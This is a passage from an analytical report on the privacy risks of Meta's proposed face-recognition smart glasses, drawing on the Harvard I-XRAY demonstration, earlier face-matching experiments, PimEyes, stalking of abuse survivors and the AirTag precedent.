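I-XRAY used a people-search site to find a home address from the name. Such sites compile public records, contact details and social media traces so that customers can look people up by name, phone number or email (Arntz, 2026, *9 million images of people’s faces exposed by reverse lookup service*). I-XRAY could also retrieve a phone number and the names of relatives. Engadget's *Students used Meta's smart glasses to automatically dox strangers via Instagram streams* reports that it could retrieve partial Social Security numbers too, which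 US banks and agencies use to check identity. Nguyen said I-XRAY also used voter registration databases, according to Biometric Update's *PimEyes says Meta glasses integration could have ‘irreversible consequences’*.

The demonstration supports much of the coalition's list, since the students went from a face to a name, a job and an address. None of these reports mentions income or health information, so that part of the list remains speculation.

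The students told the Times that their system took a minute and a half and worked on about a third of the people they tried, so "in real time" overstates its speed, and their video makes it look faster and more reliable than it was. The Times did not report how many people they tried, or whether the failures produced no name or a wrong one. A wrong name could send a wearer to somebody else's home. *AI-Powered Facial Mask Removal Is Not Suitable For Identification* (Cooper and Farid, 2026) describes a case in which an AI tool invented the hidden part of a masked immigration agent's face. People then ran a reverse image search on the result and wrongly identified the agent as the publisher of the Minnesota Star Tribune.

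A success rate of a third is unsurprising because every stage has to work. Suppose, for illustration, that the search finds a useful page for 60% of strangers, the language model picks the right name for 75% of those, and the people-search site has the right address for 75% of those names. The system would then find the right address for 0.6 × 0.75 × 0.75, or about 34%, of strangers. If the search found a useful page for 90% of strangers and nothing else changed, the total would rise to about 51%.

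### Why the students withheld the code

Nguyen and Ardayfio published the video and a guide to removing oneself from the services they had used, but withheld the code because they saw how others could misuse it, according to Student News Daily's *Students use Meta’s Ray Ban smart glasses to get personal info*. They told Henkel and Kremer (2024) in a Harvard Crimson interview, *Could Strangers Become a Thing of the Past?*, that they took a month to decide whether to post the video at all. Almost nobody they had spoken to beforehand had heard of PimEyes.

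Ardayfio defended the decision by estimating that several orders of magnitude more people would learn that such tools exist than would use them to do harm. He may be right about the numbers, but most of the video's 20 million viewers probably did nothing to protect themselves, while one new stalker could do a great deal of damage.

PimEyes' director, Giorgi Gobronidze, disagreed and told Biometric Update that the students had given malicious people a "blueprint". He said the company had banned two accounts linked to the project and was investigating six more. Withholding the code limited the harm, but probably not by much, since the two students had written it in four days.

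The students also treated their subjects rather casually. Hoda told the Times that he would have agreed to appear in the video if they had asked. The students tried to remove identifying details from the video, but 404 Media "easily" identified at least one person, according to an Ars Technica passage quoted in LISNews' *Meta smart glasses can be used to dox anyone in seconds*.

### The experiments of Acquisti, Gross and Stutzman

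Researchers had done much the same thing more than a decade earlier. *Face Recognition and Privacy in the Age of Augmented Reality* (Acquisti, Gross and Stutzman, 2014) describes three experiments the researchers first presented in 2011. They used public Facebook photos and PittPatt, a commercial face recognition program that Google later bought.

They first took 5,818 profiles of people in one North American city from a dating site whose members used pseudonyms. They compared the photos with about 111,000 faces from the Facebook profiles of people who probably lived in that city, which they had collected through a search engine without logging in. They used PittPatt to find the most similar Facebook face for each dating profile, and at least five people then judged whether the two pictures showed the same person. At least two thirds of the judges thought they definitely or probably did for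 369 profiles (6.3%), and a simple majority thought so for 610 (10.5%).

The researchers could not verify these matches because the daters had hidden their names. Some of the pairs may have been lookalikes, and the judges agreed only moderately (0.40 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). On the other hand, the researchers had only one photo for each Facebook user, and some of the daters were not on Facebook. About one in ten is a reasonable but rough estimate.

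In the campus experiment, 93 passers-by in a college building accepted the researchers' invitation to sit in front of a webcam. While each participant filled in a survey, a remote server compared three pictures of them with some 353,000 faces in photos from the college's Facebook network. The computation took about three seconds per person. Three judges later looked at the ten best matches for each participant, and all three agreed on a correct match for 31% of participants. One participant had predicted that his privacy settings would protect him, but the software found him in a photo that a friend had uploaded.

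Seven months later the researchers tried to predict private facts about the people they had identified. They invited 29 of those people to check the predictions, and 18 did. The researchers had taken five interests from each person's Facebook profile, and about three quarters of these were correct. They also estimated the first five digits of people's Social Security numbers from when and where they were born. They were right for 3 of the 18 people with two guesses, and for 5 with four guesses. The sample is tiny, but two random guesses would succeed only 0.0028% of the time.

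Acquisti and colleagues also built a phone app that combined these steps. It sent a photo to a server, found the closest match among Facebook photos, looked up the name on people-search sites and showed a predicted name and Social Security number over the person's face. If several people shared the name, the app picked one from the state the phone was in, which shows how easily an address could belong to the wrong person.

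I-XRAY succeeded about as often as the campus experiment, but its task was much harder. The campus participants sat still in front of a camera, and most belonged to the college network that supplied the photos. Nguyen and Ardayfio filmed people in public and searched the web.

In *What Facial Recognition Technology Means for Privacy and Civil Liberties*, Acquisti (2012) told a US Senate subcommittee why the method did not yet work on the whole country. Comparing one face with those of 280 million Americans would have taken the team's hardware more than four hours. The search would also have returned too many false matches, too many pictures would have been badly lit or angled, and some people would have had no photos at all. Acquisti called these obstacles temporary, and he was right about speed. PimEyes now advertises searches of more than 10 billion images in under five seconds. He also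 said that phones, and in some years glasses, might tell "the stalker in the bar the address where you live".

### Repeats in 2025 and 2026

Woodward (2025) reports in *AI glasses spark "RIP privacy" alarm in the Netherlands* that in late 2025 the Dutch technology journalist Alexander Klöpping wore smart glasses on a television programme and retrieved the names, jobs and LinkedIn profiles of people on the street within seconds. Klöpping said he wanted to scare people. The broadcast is good evidence that someone outside Harvard could identify strangers this way a year later, with commercial technology. It doesn't reliably show how often the method works, because television producers have every reason to show the successes and Woodward gives no success rate.

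*Why Do You Know That About Me?* (Perera, Pantidi and Regenbrecht, 2026) tested working face recognition glasses on 54 people in a public café to study the ethics. The participants had consented, and the researchers had trained the software on their photos and gathered information about them with PimEyes in advance. The study therefore provides little evidence about how easily the glasses could identify strangers.

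In one condition of the study by Perera and colleagues, wearers saw only each other's names. In the other, the researchers copied the subscription tiers of face search engines, so that paying users could see information about everyone and control how they themselves appeared. Participants without glasses could do neither, and the bystanders in the coalition's case are in the same position. Perera and colleagues conclude that such systems should be built around symmetry and consent.

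### Face search engines and their opt-outs

PimEyes is still running. In October 2026 it offered German users up to 75 searches a day for €32.90 a month, according to Köver. The company's home page, *Face Recognition Search Engine and Reverse Image Search*, lists more expensive plans with more searches, including one with unlimited searches. The company's figures need some caution, since the same page gives its accuracy as both 99.5% and 98%, and its number of users as both "500K+" and "millions".

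European authorities have done little to stop it. Since February 2025 the EU has prohibited AI systems that build face recognition databases by scraping images indiscriminately from the internet. Köver thinks this ban very probably covers PimEyes, but Germany only named an authority to enforce it in summer 2026, and that authority would not say whether it was investigating. The privacy group noyb is backing a lawsuit against Hamburg's data protection authority, which spent more than five years on a complaint about PimEyes. According to noyb's *No action taken against PimEyes*, the authority considered the company's conduct unlawful but took no effective action because PimEyes appeared to be in Dubai and did not answer. The company had earlier given its location as Poland, the Seychelles and Belize. The suit dates from 30 April 2026, according to *No tolerance for biometric mass surveillance*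 (kantorkel, 2026), a statement from the Chaos Computer Club, a hackers' association that supports the suit.

PimEyes also has rivals. FaceCheck.ID's *Reverse Image Search* advertises an API, which lets other software submit searches automatically, and the service covers social media, news sites and mugshots. PimEyes offers no API, which Biometric Update found somewhat reassuring after the Harvard video. FaceSearch's *Find where your face appears online* offers two free searches and plans from $5 a week.

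People can ask PimEyes to exclude their face from its results. I-XRAY failed to identify the 404 Media reporter Joseph Cox because he had opted out, according to LISNews. Nguyen said people could "instantly delete" themselves and make the tool ineffective.

Opting out of face search engines can be difficult and gives limited protection. PimEyes asks people who opt out for a selfie and a redacted government ID, according to Biometric Update's *Pimeyes responds to US senator’s claims of enabling ICE doxing*. In a 2024 consumer alert, the Cook County State's Attorney's Office in Illinois found the company's instructions about the ID contradictory and urged residents not to reveal their names. In the Hamburg case, PimEyes did not answer the complainant's deletion request. Opting out of PimEyes also has no effect on FaceCheck.ID, which has its own removal form, or on any new service. Ardayfio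 and Nguyen conceded to Henkel and Kremer that engines without any opt-out could take PimEyes' place.

People could instead remove their addresses from people-search sites. The students did this for themselves but left their faces searchable, according to The Star. This makes sense for someone with a public career who mainly fears strangers coming to their home. But a stranger could still learn their name and where they work or study, which may be enough to find them.

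PimEyes says that it polices misuse. It told a US senator that it had blocked 6,998 accounts between January and early November 2025, and that its own systems had prompted 99.92% of its 14,424 enforcement actions, according to Biometric Update. Outside reports therefore prompted only about a dozen. The company presents this as a sign of good detection, but it could equally mean that people rarely find out that someone has searched for their face, and so can't report it.

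### What a stranger can do with a name

Knowing a person's name makes stalking easier. A man who notices a woman on a train can normally learn no more about her once she gets off, but with her name he may find her employer, her address and her relatives, and can choose when to see her again. Donald Bell of the Project On Government Oversight, a US watchdog, warned in Context that glasses that reveal a passing woman's name and address could lead to stalking. Henkel and Kremer write that people have reportedly used PimEyes to stalk women and girls. A violent former partner already knows his victim's name, so the glasses would mainly help him find a victim who has moved.

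The best evidence on fraud comes from the Harvard video. At the station, Ardayfio greets a stranger by name and says he thinks they met through the Cambridge Community Foundation. She smiles, says "Oh, yeah," and gets up. A con artist would want this kind of opening, and a few facts from the web were enough to produce it. Arntz lists impersonation and targeted phishing (fraudulent messages tailored to the recipient) among the risks of linking a face to names, addresses and phone numbers. Partial Social Security numbers would also help with identity theft.

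The demonstration shows that scammers could use the method, but not that they do, and the April letter cites no case of it. Most fraudsters work remotely and need many victims, so walking around a station to find them one at a time would be slow. Face recognition glasses seem better suited to fraud that targets a particular person or depends on meeting the victim.

Of the two coalition letters, only the March one mentions blackmailers. A 2025 letter to PimEyes from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office also mentions blackmail, along with scams, identity theft and stalking. Blackburn is a Republican whose main complaint was that activists were identifying immigration officers, so the worry extends beyond Meta's critics on the left.

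A blackmailer needs to know something the victim wants to hide, who the victim is, and how to contact them. Smart glasses could record a person leaving a clinic or meeting a lover, and face recognition could supply the name. The dating-site experiment, which did not need glasses, is more directly relevant to blackmail than I-XRAY because it linked real names to profiles that people had deliberately kept anonymous.

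Vivek's *The privacy nightmare of smart glasses turns real* describes the nearest documented case, in which someone filmed a woman with smart glasses and asked for payment to take the video down. Lawyers quoted in the underlying report doubted that this met the usual definition of blackmail, but thought such a demand could still count as a threat. The pressure came from the video, and the account does not involve face recognition. The case shows that people will try to extort money with smart glasses, but the claim that a naming feature would lead to blackmail is still a prediction.

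### Does it matter if the capability already exists?

Meta responded to the Harvard video by pointing out that the method "would work with any camera, phone or recording device". Its spokesperson, Andy Stone, added that the glasses at least have a light. According to the Oman Observer, Meta made a related point about NameTag in February 2026, telling the Times that "some products already exist in the market". On this view, Meta would achieve little by holding back.

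Gobronidze made a similar defence of PimEyes, telling Biometric Update that if his company vanished, people could still exploit data brokers, social media and public archives. He and Stone are right that their companies supply only one part of the chain, but by that reasoning no supplier is responsible for what the whole chain does. NameTag would also weaken Meta's defence, because Meta would then provide the recognition as well as the camera.

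The strongest support for the objection is that a man with a phone and no smart glasses can photograph a stranger, run a search on PimEyes and read the results himself.

| | Phone and PimEyes | I-XRAY | NameTag, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | About $30 a month | About $300 for glasses, plus $30 a month | Price of the glasses; no separate fee reported |
| Effort | A manual search for each person | Four days of coding, then automatic | Little or none |
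| Speed | Search in under 5 seconds, plus reading time | About 90 seconds | Probably almost immediate |
| Concealment | Phone has to point at the face | Ordinary-looking glasses with the light on | Same glasses; use of the light unknown |
| Who can be named | People with photos on the open web | People with photos on the open web | People the wearer has met, connections or public accounts, depending on the version |
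| What comes back | Web pages | Name, job, address, phone number, relatives | A name or profile |
| Potential users | More than 500,000, by PimEyes' count | Two students | Buyers of more than seven million pairs in 2025 alone |

The cost would hardly change. Reason's *Glasses Equipped with Facial Recognition Are in Our Future* puts the students' costs at $300 for the glasses and $30 a month for the search engine, and Collins (2026), in *Your Glasses Shouldn’t Be Able to Dox Me*, found the glasses for about $250. A subscription will not deter a stalker who is prepared to follow someone home. Neither will four days of coding, since he can search by hand, and AI coding tools have probably shortened the job since 2024.

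Effort matters much more to people who act on a whim. A man who is mildly curious about a woman at the next table might not photograph her and pay for a face search engine, but he might well ask his glasses who she is. Most such questions would be harmless, but with millions of wearers, even a small share asked with bad intentions would be a large number. Some people would also go further than they had planned because the first step was so easy. This effect on casual users is the best support for the coalition's claim of a "far bigger threat", although nobody has measured it.

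Hoda's case shows that speed makes little difference when someone has picked out one person, but it matters a great deal for naming a crowd. At 90 seconds each, I-XRAY would need almost two hours to use up the 75 daily searches in PimEyes' cheapest plan. With a success rate of a third, that would give about 25 names. *Meta's smart glasses companion app ships a complete, dormant face-recognition pipeline* (Buchodi, 2026) found that NameTag compared faces with a gallery on the phone. Meta would presumably have no reason to charge per search, and NameTag could check everyone who walked past.

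Stone's reply overlooks concealment. According to Engadget, the students chose Meta's glasses because "they look almost indistinguishable from regular glasses". Other cameras would have worked technically, but holding up a phone invites questions. The light did not help Hoda, and some owners physically disable it (Horne, 2026, *Meta’s smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize*). But these problems already exist with the glasses on sale now, and NameTag would make concealment worse only if it ran without the light, as the AI assistant sometimes can.

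Pressing Meta is also practical even though PimEyes exists, because Meta has known offices and a brand to protect, whereas regulators in Hamburg could not get an answer from PimEyes. Companies have restricted face recognition before. Google banned face recognition apps from the official store for its Glass headset in 2013, according to Acquisti and colleagues, and the makers of an unrelated app, also called NameTag, pressed Google to reverse the ban. Such bans don't stop determined people, but they keep most customers from getting the capability.

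Whether NameTag would make strangers easier to identify depends on whose faces are in its gallery. If it held only people the wearer had met, as Bosworth described, PimEyes would work better for identifying a stranger. If it held public Instagram accounts, Meta might be able to name many of the people on whom I-XRAY failed, because Gobronidze says that PimEyes does not index pages behind a login, which leaves out much of social media. Even if the glasses showed only a name, the wearer could type it into a people-search site to find an address.

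## Abuse survivors, women and children

The coalition's warning that abusers and stalkers would use NameTag against women covers three threats. A stranger could learn the name of a woman he has just seen. A violent former partner could get an alert when the woman who left him comes into view. He could also identify the people who help her, such as a friend with a spare room or a worker at a shelter. These threats depend on different galleries of faces, and the version of NameTag that would best protect women from strangers would do little to protect them from men they already know.

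### Which gallery each threat needs

NameTag could tell a stranger a woman's name only if the gallery included public accounts and she had one. Limiting the gallery to people the wearer has met would offer less protection than it seems to, because a man can meet a woman by walking up to her. Pickup artists, who approach women in public and often film it, commonly ask for an Instagram handle. Under the version Andrew Bosworth described in July, a man who got a name this way could tell the glasses to remember her, and they could alert him the next time she walked past.

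An abuser who already knows his victim could use a much more limited form of face recognition. Bosworth's version would recognise anyone the wearer had chosen to add, so a man could add his partner while they still lived together, and she might never find out. A gallery of his Meta connections would include her only while they stayed connected, so she could probably remove herself by blocking him. If the gallery instead held public accounts, she would be in it only if she kept one, and a woman in hiding has good reason not to.

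An abuser can recognise the woman he is looking for without help, but the glasses would help if she passed in a crowd he wasn't studying, or had changed her hair and clothes. Searching for one person would also produce few false alerts. At an illustrative rate of one false match per million comparisons, a man whose glasses checked 10,000 people outside a station every day would get a false alert about once in a hundred days. The software might still miss her from the side or at a distance, and he would have to be at the right station. Recognition that ran all day, as the reported "super sensing" glasses might allow, would help him more, because he could go about his business and wait for an alert.

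An abuser who has never met a survivor's helpers would need a gallery of public accounts, or a face search engine like the one the Harvard students used, to name them. The survivor can't do much about this beyond closing her own accounts, because her sister's friend or her support worker may have a public profile and not think to hide it. Bosworth's version would not give the abuser their names, but it might let him mark the face of someone he had seen with her so that he could follow that person later.

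| Threat | People the wearer has met or told it to remember | The wearer's Meta connections | Public accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger learns a woman's name | Only if she gives it to him | No | Yes, if she has a public account |
| An abuser gets an alert when his victim appears | Yes | While they stay connected | Only if she has a public account |
| An abuser identifies her helpers | No, but it might flag a face he has seen before | Only people he already knows | Yes, if they have public accounts |

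Domestic abuse charities warned about the plan within a week of the New York Times story. In The Independent's *Meta’s plans for AI facial recognition smart glasses*, Emma Pickering, head of the technology abuse team at Refuge, a large British charity, called the plan a "direct and serious risk" to survivors and said instant identification could enable abusers "to locate and track them". This somewhat overstates what the glasses can do alone, since they can only recognise a woman who is already in front of them. The claim is more accurate if the abuser learns something he can use afterwards, such as her new name or the name of the person she is staying with.

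### How survivors stay hidden

*Stop Following Me!* (Turk and Hutchings, 2023), a University of Cambridge study of tracking devices, summarises a framework by Matthews and colleagues that divides abusive relationships into three phases. During physical control, the abuser can access the victim's phone and accounts. During escape, she has to hide what she is doing while she cuts ties. In the last phase, life apart, she starts over and tries to avoid falling back under his control.

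Face recognition matters most after a survivor has left her abuser. By then she may have replaced her phone, number and passwords, but she still has the same face. Moving to another town protects her because almost nobody there knows who she is, and those who see her have no way of telling him. A new name protects her because a search for the old one doesn't find her. Software that matched an old photo captioned with her former name to a recent one on an employer's website would give whoever ran the search her new name and workplace.

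A confidential shelter is even more vulnerable. Its address may be secret, but residents have to go to work, court and the shops. If an abuser or someone acting for him recognises one resident near the door, he has found the building, and every other woman inside is less safe too. EPIC made a similar point about support groups in its February letters to regulators, quoted in EPIC's *WIRED* (2026).

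Some abusers pursue women into shelters. The charity Refuge describes the case of Mina, who left her smartwatch behind when she fled. Her abuser used the cloud accounts linked to it to find her emergency accommodation. She later got rid of the watch, but a private investigator he had hired found her at her next shelter, apparently using tracking technology. The police told Mina that no crime had occurred because she had "not come to any harm".

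Nobody in Mina's case is known to have used face recognition, and the linked accounts led to her more directly than a camera could have. In a debate about NameTag, the investigator is more worrying than her former husband, because software that recognises a woman is far more useful to someone who has never met her. If the glasses recognised only people the wearer had met, an investigator would need a way to enrol her from a photograph, and it is unclear from Bosworth's description whether the glasses would allow that.

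Abusers also tend to use whatever a product already offers. Turk and Hutchings cite interviews by Freed and colleagues, who describe the abuser as a "UI-bound adversary", someone without special technical skill who uses a product's ordinary screens and buttons. That is a good reason to take a built-in feature that names people seriously, though such abusers can already use PimEyes.

Referrals to Refuge's technology abuse team rose from 512 in 2024 to 829 in 2025, according to The Independent. Refuge says the last quarter of 2025 was the busiest on record and that referrals of survivors under 30 rose by 24%. Turk and Hutchings cite an older Refuge figure that 72% of abuse cases involved technology, and research by Sambasivan in South Asia in which 66% of participants reported cyberstalking. Refuge's numbers cover only people who reached one charity, so they don't show how common such abuse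 is in the population, and better awareness or more staff could explain part of the rise. Refuge has also noticed more abusers secretly recording survivors with smart glasses, but it does not give a number.

### What men already do with the glasses

There is no publicly known case of anyone stalking a victim with glasses that recognise faces, so the coalition's central fear about women is still a prediction. Reporters, researchers and police have instead documented covert filming. The lack of known cases is weak evidence that such stalking has never happened, because a victim would rarely learn how a man had found out her name.

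In autumn 2025 the University of San Francisco sent students a campus-wide alert about a man in Ray-Ban Meta glasses who approached women with unwanted comments and questions about dating, and who seemed to be posting the encounters online (SFist, 2025). 404 Media's *Meta's Ray-Ban Glasses Users Film and Harass Massage Parlor Workers* reports that other men have worn the glasses into massage parlours, asked the workers for sex and posted the videos on Instagram, some on accounts with hundreds of thousands of followers. In a few of the videos the women discuss specific acts and prices, and attaching a name to one of these videos could seriously harm the woman in it.

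Joanne Gray, Marcus Carter and Ben Egliston have made the most systematic study of the genre, analysing 350 Instagram videos of men approaching women in public, posted between September 2023 and March 2026. They classified around 60% of the interactions in a subset of covert first-person videos as potential harassment, according to the University of Sydney's *Smart glasses pose new harassment risks, new research suggests* (2026). About 43% of the videos drew abusive comments about the women, some of which revealed personal details.

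The researchers searched for hashtags and keywords that pickup artists use and included videos that looked staged, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Show How Meta's 'Pervert Glasses' Are Used to Harass Women*. The percentages therefore apply to a particular kind of video and are weak evidence about the average owner of the glasses. Gray and colleagues also found that harassment tended to be more severe when the filming was more covert. Concealment may embolden men, but those who plan to harass someone also have more reason to hide the camera.

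One woman's experience comes fairly close to what the coalition fears. A man filmed her with Meta glasses and posted the video, and her phone number appeared with it. She told the BBC, whose report 404 Media summarises, that callers "bombarded" her for weeks. Men came to her workplace, repeated lines from the video and demanded her social media details. Her case shows that some men will pursue a stranger once they know how to reach her, which is the step in the coalition's argument that sceptics might most want evidence for. But these men had watched the video, whereas NameTag would identify people to the wearer of the glasses, who in this case had already spoken to her.

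Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, promised in July 2026 to take down pickup videos that harass people, Fortune (2026) reported. Almost a month later, 404 Media's reporter still easily found "pages and pages" of them. The problem is partly that these videos can look like ordinary conversations, so moderators who look for nudity, threats or open abuse may see nothing to remove. Meta is unusually well placed to act because it designs the glasses and runs the site where many of the videos end up.

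Police responses vary. Oonagh, a British woman, reported a covert video to Sussex Police, who told her they could do nothing, according to The Independent. In France, the Paris prosecutor's cybercrime division confirmed in September 2026 that it was investigating several men who had filmed women through smart glasses and posted the clips to TikTok. It is investigating privacy offences, sexual harassment and, where men touched the women, sexual assault. YAC News' *Meta glasses used to film women and girls without consent* (2026) lists the French case alongside arrests in Barcelona and Girona in 2025 and a Seoul investigation that began in July 2026. It also reports that e-Enfance, a French child protection helpline, had heard from about 30 women by late September, up from about 20 earlier that month.

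YAC News is a campaigning outlet, and these are accusations, not convictions. It attributes all the cases to Meta's glasses in its headline, but often refers only to "smart glasses" or "camera glasses" in the article. Most of the devices were probably Meta's, since the company had 94% of the market for AI glasses without a display in the first half of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research.

### Children

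The April letter predicts that abusers would use NameTag to "identify, track, and harm children". Its main evidence about young people is the Washington Post report on girls who feared classmates with Meta glasses. That fear is reasonable, but NameTag would add little to it because classmates mostly know one another's names. The bigger worry in a school is that boys could misuse secret footage. Stephanie Wescott, a researcher at Monash University, told UMSU, the University of Melbourne student union, that smart glasses could expand gendered harassment by making covert recording "easier and harder to detect". McGlynn, a law professor, worries that people could add "nudify" software, which produces fake naked images of real people.

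Boston police charged a man in August 2026 for allegedly filming children as they changed at a public pond, according to YAC News. Police in Hyogo, Japan, arrested a self-described teacher in July in another covert filming case, but YAC News does not say whether he had filmed pupils.

A man at a pond who used NameTag on a young child would probably learn little. Instagram bars children under 13 from having accounts, so even a gallery of public accounts should contain few of them. Teenagers with public profiles would be more exposed. So would a child whose parent was nearby and had a public account, because the parent's name may be enough to find the family.

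An abusive parent could have enrolled his child's face in his glasses before the family fled. Children's faces change quickly, so the stored faceprint would gradually become less useful. In the first months, though, the child could be easier to find than the mother, since pupils arrive and leave at fixed times through the same few school gates. Recognising the child would also lead him to the mother.

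Meta advises wearers to turn the glasses off in schools and to be mindful when taking photos around minors. The advice is sensible, but the wearers who most need it are the least likely to follow it. Some schools, courts and restaurants have banned the glasses, according to Ars Technica's *As demand for Meta AI glasses explodes* (2026). Schools can enforce a ban in their classrooms but not on the pavement outside.

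### The capture light and the trade in defeating it

Meta's main protection for all these people is the capture light, which has no off switch (Meta, 2026). Only the wearer hears the shutter sound, because Meta considered a loud one impractical.

Meta announced tamper protection in July 2026. It also removes advertisements from people who offer to disable the recording light, and says it takes legal action against sellers outside its own platforms. These measures are useful because they make covert filming harder for people who might buy a modified pair but would not modify the glasses themselves.

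On 27 August, Meta moved to close a gap left by the July update with a change that stops the camera if someone covers the light during a recording. *Meta Moved Its Capture LED Check From the Start of a Recording* (Kuo, 2026) quotes Alex Himel, the Meta vice president responsible for the glasses, as saying that "only a tiny minority" of people try to get around the protections. He may be right, but Meta gave no figure, and one in a thousand of the pairs sold in 2025 would be about 7,000. Kuo also cites an Engadget report from the same month that wearers could still defeat the light cheaply without the glasses detecting it. Meta had not said which models received the August change.

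Even an intact light does not help someone who isn't looking at it. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a study of privacy between wearers and bystanders, cites earlier research finding that such lights fail when people are distracted, face away or have a sensory impairment. A woman at a gym has little chance of seeing the light if a man approaches her from behind. Meta has started an education campaign, with a billboard in Los Angeles explaining what the light means, which should help people who see the light but don't understand it.

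A more basic problem for a survivor in hiding is that NameTag might run without the light. Biometric Update's *AI glasses reveal widening gap between Meta’s privacy safeguards and AI ambitions* points out that Meta promises the light only for photos and videos that the glasses save for the wearer. Meta could give recognition its own signal, perhaps in another colour, but she would see it only once she was in front of the camera, when the software might already have recognised her. The July and August measures therefore weaken the coalition's case about covert filming somewhat, but barely affect its case about recognition.

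### What happened with AirTags

The coalition predicted that abusers would adopt a convenient consumer product, and Apple's AirTag is a good precedent. Apple launched the coin-sized tag in 2021 to help people find their keys and luggage. The tag sends out a Bluetooth signal, nearby Apple devices detect it and report their own location, and Apple's servers pass that location to the tag's owner. A man who hides one in a woman's bag or car can therefore track her from anywhere.

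AirTags and Samsung's equivalent track people well enough for stalking. *I Tag, You Tag, Everybody Tags!* (2023) found that they could locate half of a person's movements to within 10 metres, with a delay of one hour. Following someone in real time was less practical, since locating them even to within 100 metres usually took at least ten minutes, but a stalker can find out where a woman sleeps without real-time data.

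Apple received more than 40,000 reports of AirTag stalking between April 2021 and April 2024, or about 1,100 a month, according to court filings described in MacRumors' *Apple Faces Dozens of Lawsuits Over AirTag Stalking After Class Action Denied* (2026). Some reports may have been false alarms, perhaps from people who had borrowed a relative's bag, while victims who never found a tag would not have reported anything. The filings also quote internal documents in which Apple expected its safeguards to "deter as opposed to prevent malicious use" and admitted that it "should have consulted domestic abuse organizations" about its tracking policy before shipping.

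Apple included safeguards from the start. An AirTag away from its owner would eventually chirp, and an iPhone would warn its user about an unknown tag moving with them. According to the lawsuits, the warning could at first take 72 hours. Android users had even less protection. Heinrich, Bittner and Hollick (2022), in *AirGuard*, found Apple's Android app unconvincing and built their own, which tens of thousands of people used. Automatic alerts for both kinds of phone arrived only in May 2024, three years after the launch (Tsai, *Unwanted Tracking Alerts in iOS and Android*, 2024).

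Turk and Hutchings tested the safeguards of five tracker brands with the Assassins' Guild, a Cambridge student society whose members hunt one another in a game. They handed out 40 trackers for players to plant on their targets. The targets knew someone might be tracking them and had an incentive to find the device, yet they rarely used the anti-stalking features and got little help from them. Frightened survivors might check more carefully than students playing a game, but most people with a tag in their bag don't know to look for one.

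The alerts have improved since then. In an experiment reported in *The Hidden Cost of Location Tracking* (Gerhardt and Fassl, 2025), 50 people carried an unfamiliar AirTag. All 25 iPhone users received a warning, but only 14 of the 25 Android users did, even though every phone supported the alerts. With so few phones, the true Android rate could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to three quarters. Most warnings came after the person had arrived home. Apple and Google designed them that way to avoid false alarms about strangers' tags on a bus, but a stalker may therefore have the address before his victim knows about the tag.

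For *AirTag-Facilitated Stalking Protection*, Gerhardt, Fassl and colleagues gave 19 people a disguised AirTag without telling them what it was. Many ignored the warning, which reads "AirTag Found Moving With You" and does not mention stalking. A person who has never heard of an AirTag could easily miss its meaning. One participant mentioned switching off the phone, which has no effect on the tag.

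The lawsuits have been less informative than the experiments, because no court has yet decided whether Apple did enough. Plaintiffs in a 2022 case called the $29 AirTag "the weapon of choice of stalkers and abusers" (Insurance Journal, 2024). In March 2026, a federal judge in California refused to certify three nationwide classes of victims (Mealey's, *Judge Declines To Certify Class Of AirTag 'Stalking' Victims Suing Apple*, 2026). According to MacRumors, the judge reasoned that state laws differ and each stalking case is individual, so the ruling did not settle whether Apple was at fault. More than 30 people then sued separately.

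*Oregon woman sues Apple over ‘AirTag stalking claims* (Sellers, 2026) describes a later suit by a woman who alleges that her former boyfriend taped an AirTag under her car. She says she never received a warning (AppleInsider, *AirTag stalking victim says iPhone didn't warn her, so she's suing Apple*, 2026). Another suit concerns alerts that someone had turned off (AppleInsider, *AirTag lawsuit challenges how easily tracking alerts can be disabled*, 2026). Being able to turn off alerts would be a particular danger for a woman who still lives with her abuser, since he may have access to her phone.

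### How far the comparison goes

The comparison with AirTags supports the coalition on several points. Apple, a large company, sold a cheap, convenient product for an innocent purpose, and abusers, who needed no technical skill to misuse it, did so often enough to produce tens of thousands of reports. Apple foresaw some of this and released the product anyway, then spent years improving protections that still leave much of the work to victims. Sellers also began offering AirTags that make no sound, to defeat the safeguards. After AirTags, the idea that abusers would bother with NameTag should probably seem less far-fetched.

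NameTag would not necessarily produce as much stalking as AirTags. An AirTag shows a stalker where his victim is even when he is miles away, while the glasses recognise only people in view. A man who can still get to his partner's car or handbag would find a tag much more useful than the glasses. The glasses would matter more once she has left and he can no longer plant anything on her.

Meta could also cite AirTags to argue that it should be allowed to launch NameTag with safeguards and improve them later. Apple kept selling AirTags and added alerts, which now reach iPhone users reliably, though late. Many people would consider that tolerable for a device that millions find useful.

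But the alerts depend on the tag travelling with the victim and continuing to send out a signal, so that her phone can detect the same unknown device near her at work, on the train and at home. With face recognition, she carries no device for her phone to detect. The glasses take a picture from across the street, the wearer's phone compares two lists of numbers, and he can walk on moments later. SmarterArticles' *Meta Built Face Recognition for Smart Glasses* (2026), summarising WIRED's findings, notes that the code in Meta's app included no notice to the person it identified.

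A programmer named Pawel Szydlowski has released Zuckoff, an app that lets bystanders detect Meta's glasses nearby, according to Slashdot's *'Zuckoff' App Detects Meta Smartglasses, as Meta Plans Camera-Free Version* (2026). The app does not detect whether the glasses have matched a face. On a busy street it might warn a survivor about a dozen wearers who had no interest in her, and the warnings would become more frequent and less useful as sales grew.

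Meta itself could warn people when its glasses recognise them, if they have Meta accounts. The wearer's phone would have to report each match to Meta's servers, which would create a record of who saw whom and when. A survivor who had closed her accounts would get no warning. Meta could instead keep a list of faces that its glasses must never recognise, but she would have to give the company her faceprint to get on it. A survivor who learns that her former partner's glasses have recognised her outside her new home may have to move again, because she can't disable them as she could an AirTag, by taking out its battery.

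## Immigrants, protesters and federal agents

The coalition argues that Customs and Border Protection (CBP) and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) could use NameTag to automate the targeting of immigrants and to watch protesters. Federal immigration agents already carry phones with face recognition software that can search hundreds of millions of government records, so the strength of this argument depends on what Meta's glasses would add.

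### Agents in Meta's glasses

The coalition's evidence is a raid outside a Home Depot in Los Angeles on 30 June 2025. 404 Media's *A CBP Agent Wore Meta Smart Glasses to an Immigration Raid* describes photos and videos of a masked, uniformed CBP agent wearing the glasses there. The outlet verified the footage but could not confirm that he recorded anything. Nobody has suggested that he used the glasses to identify anyone, and they had no built-in face recognition. Biometric Update's *CBP’s body-worn camera rules collide with consumer AI glasses* raises more innocent possibilities, including that he wore them as sunglasses or as a headset for phone calls.

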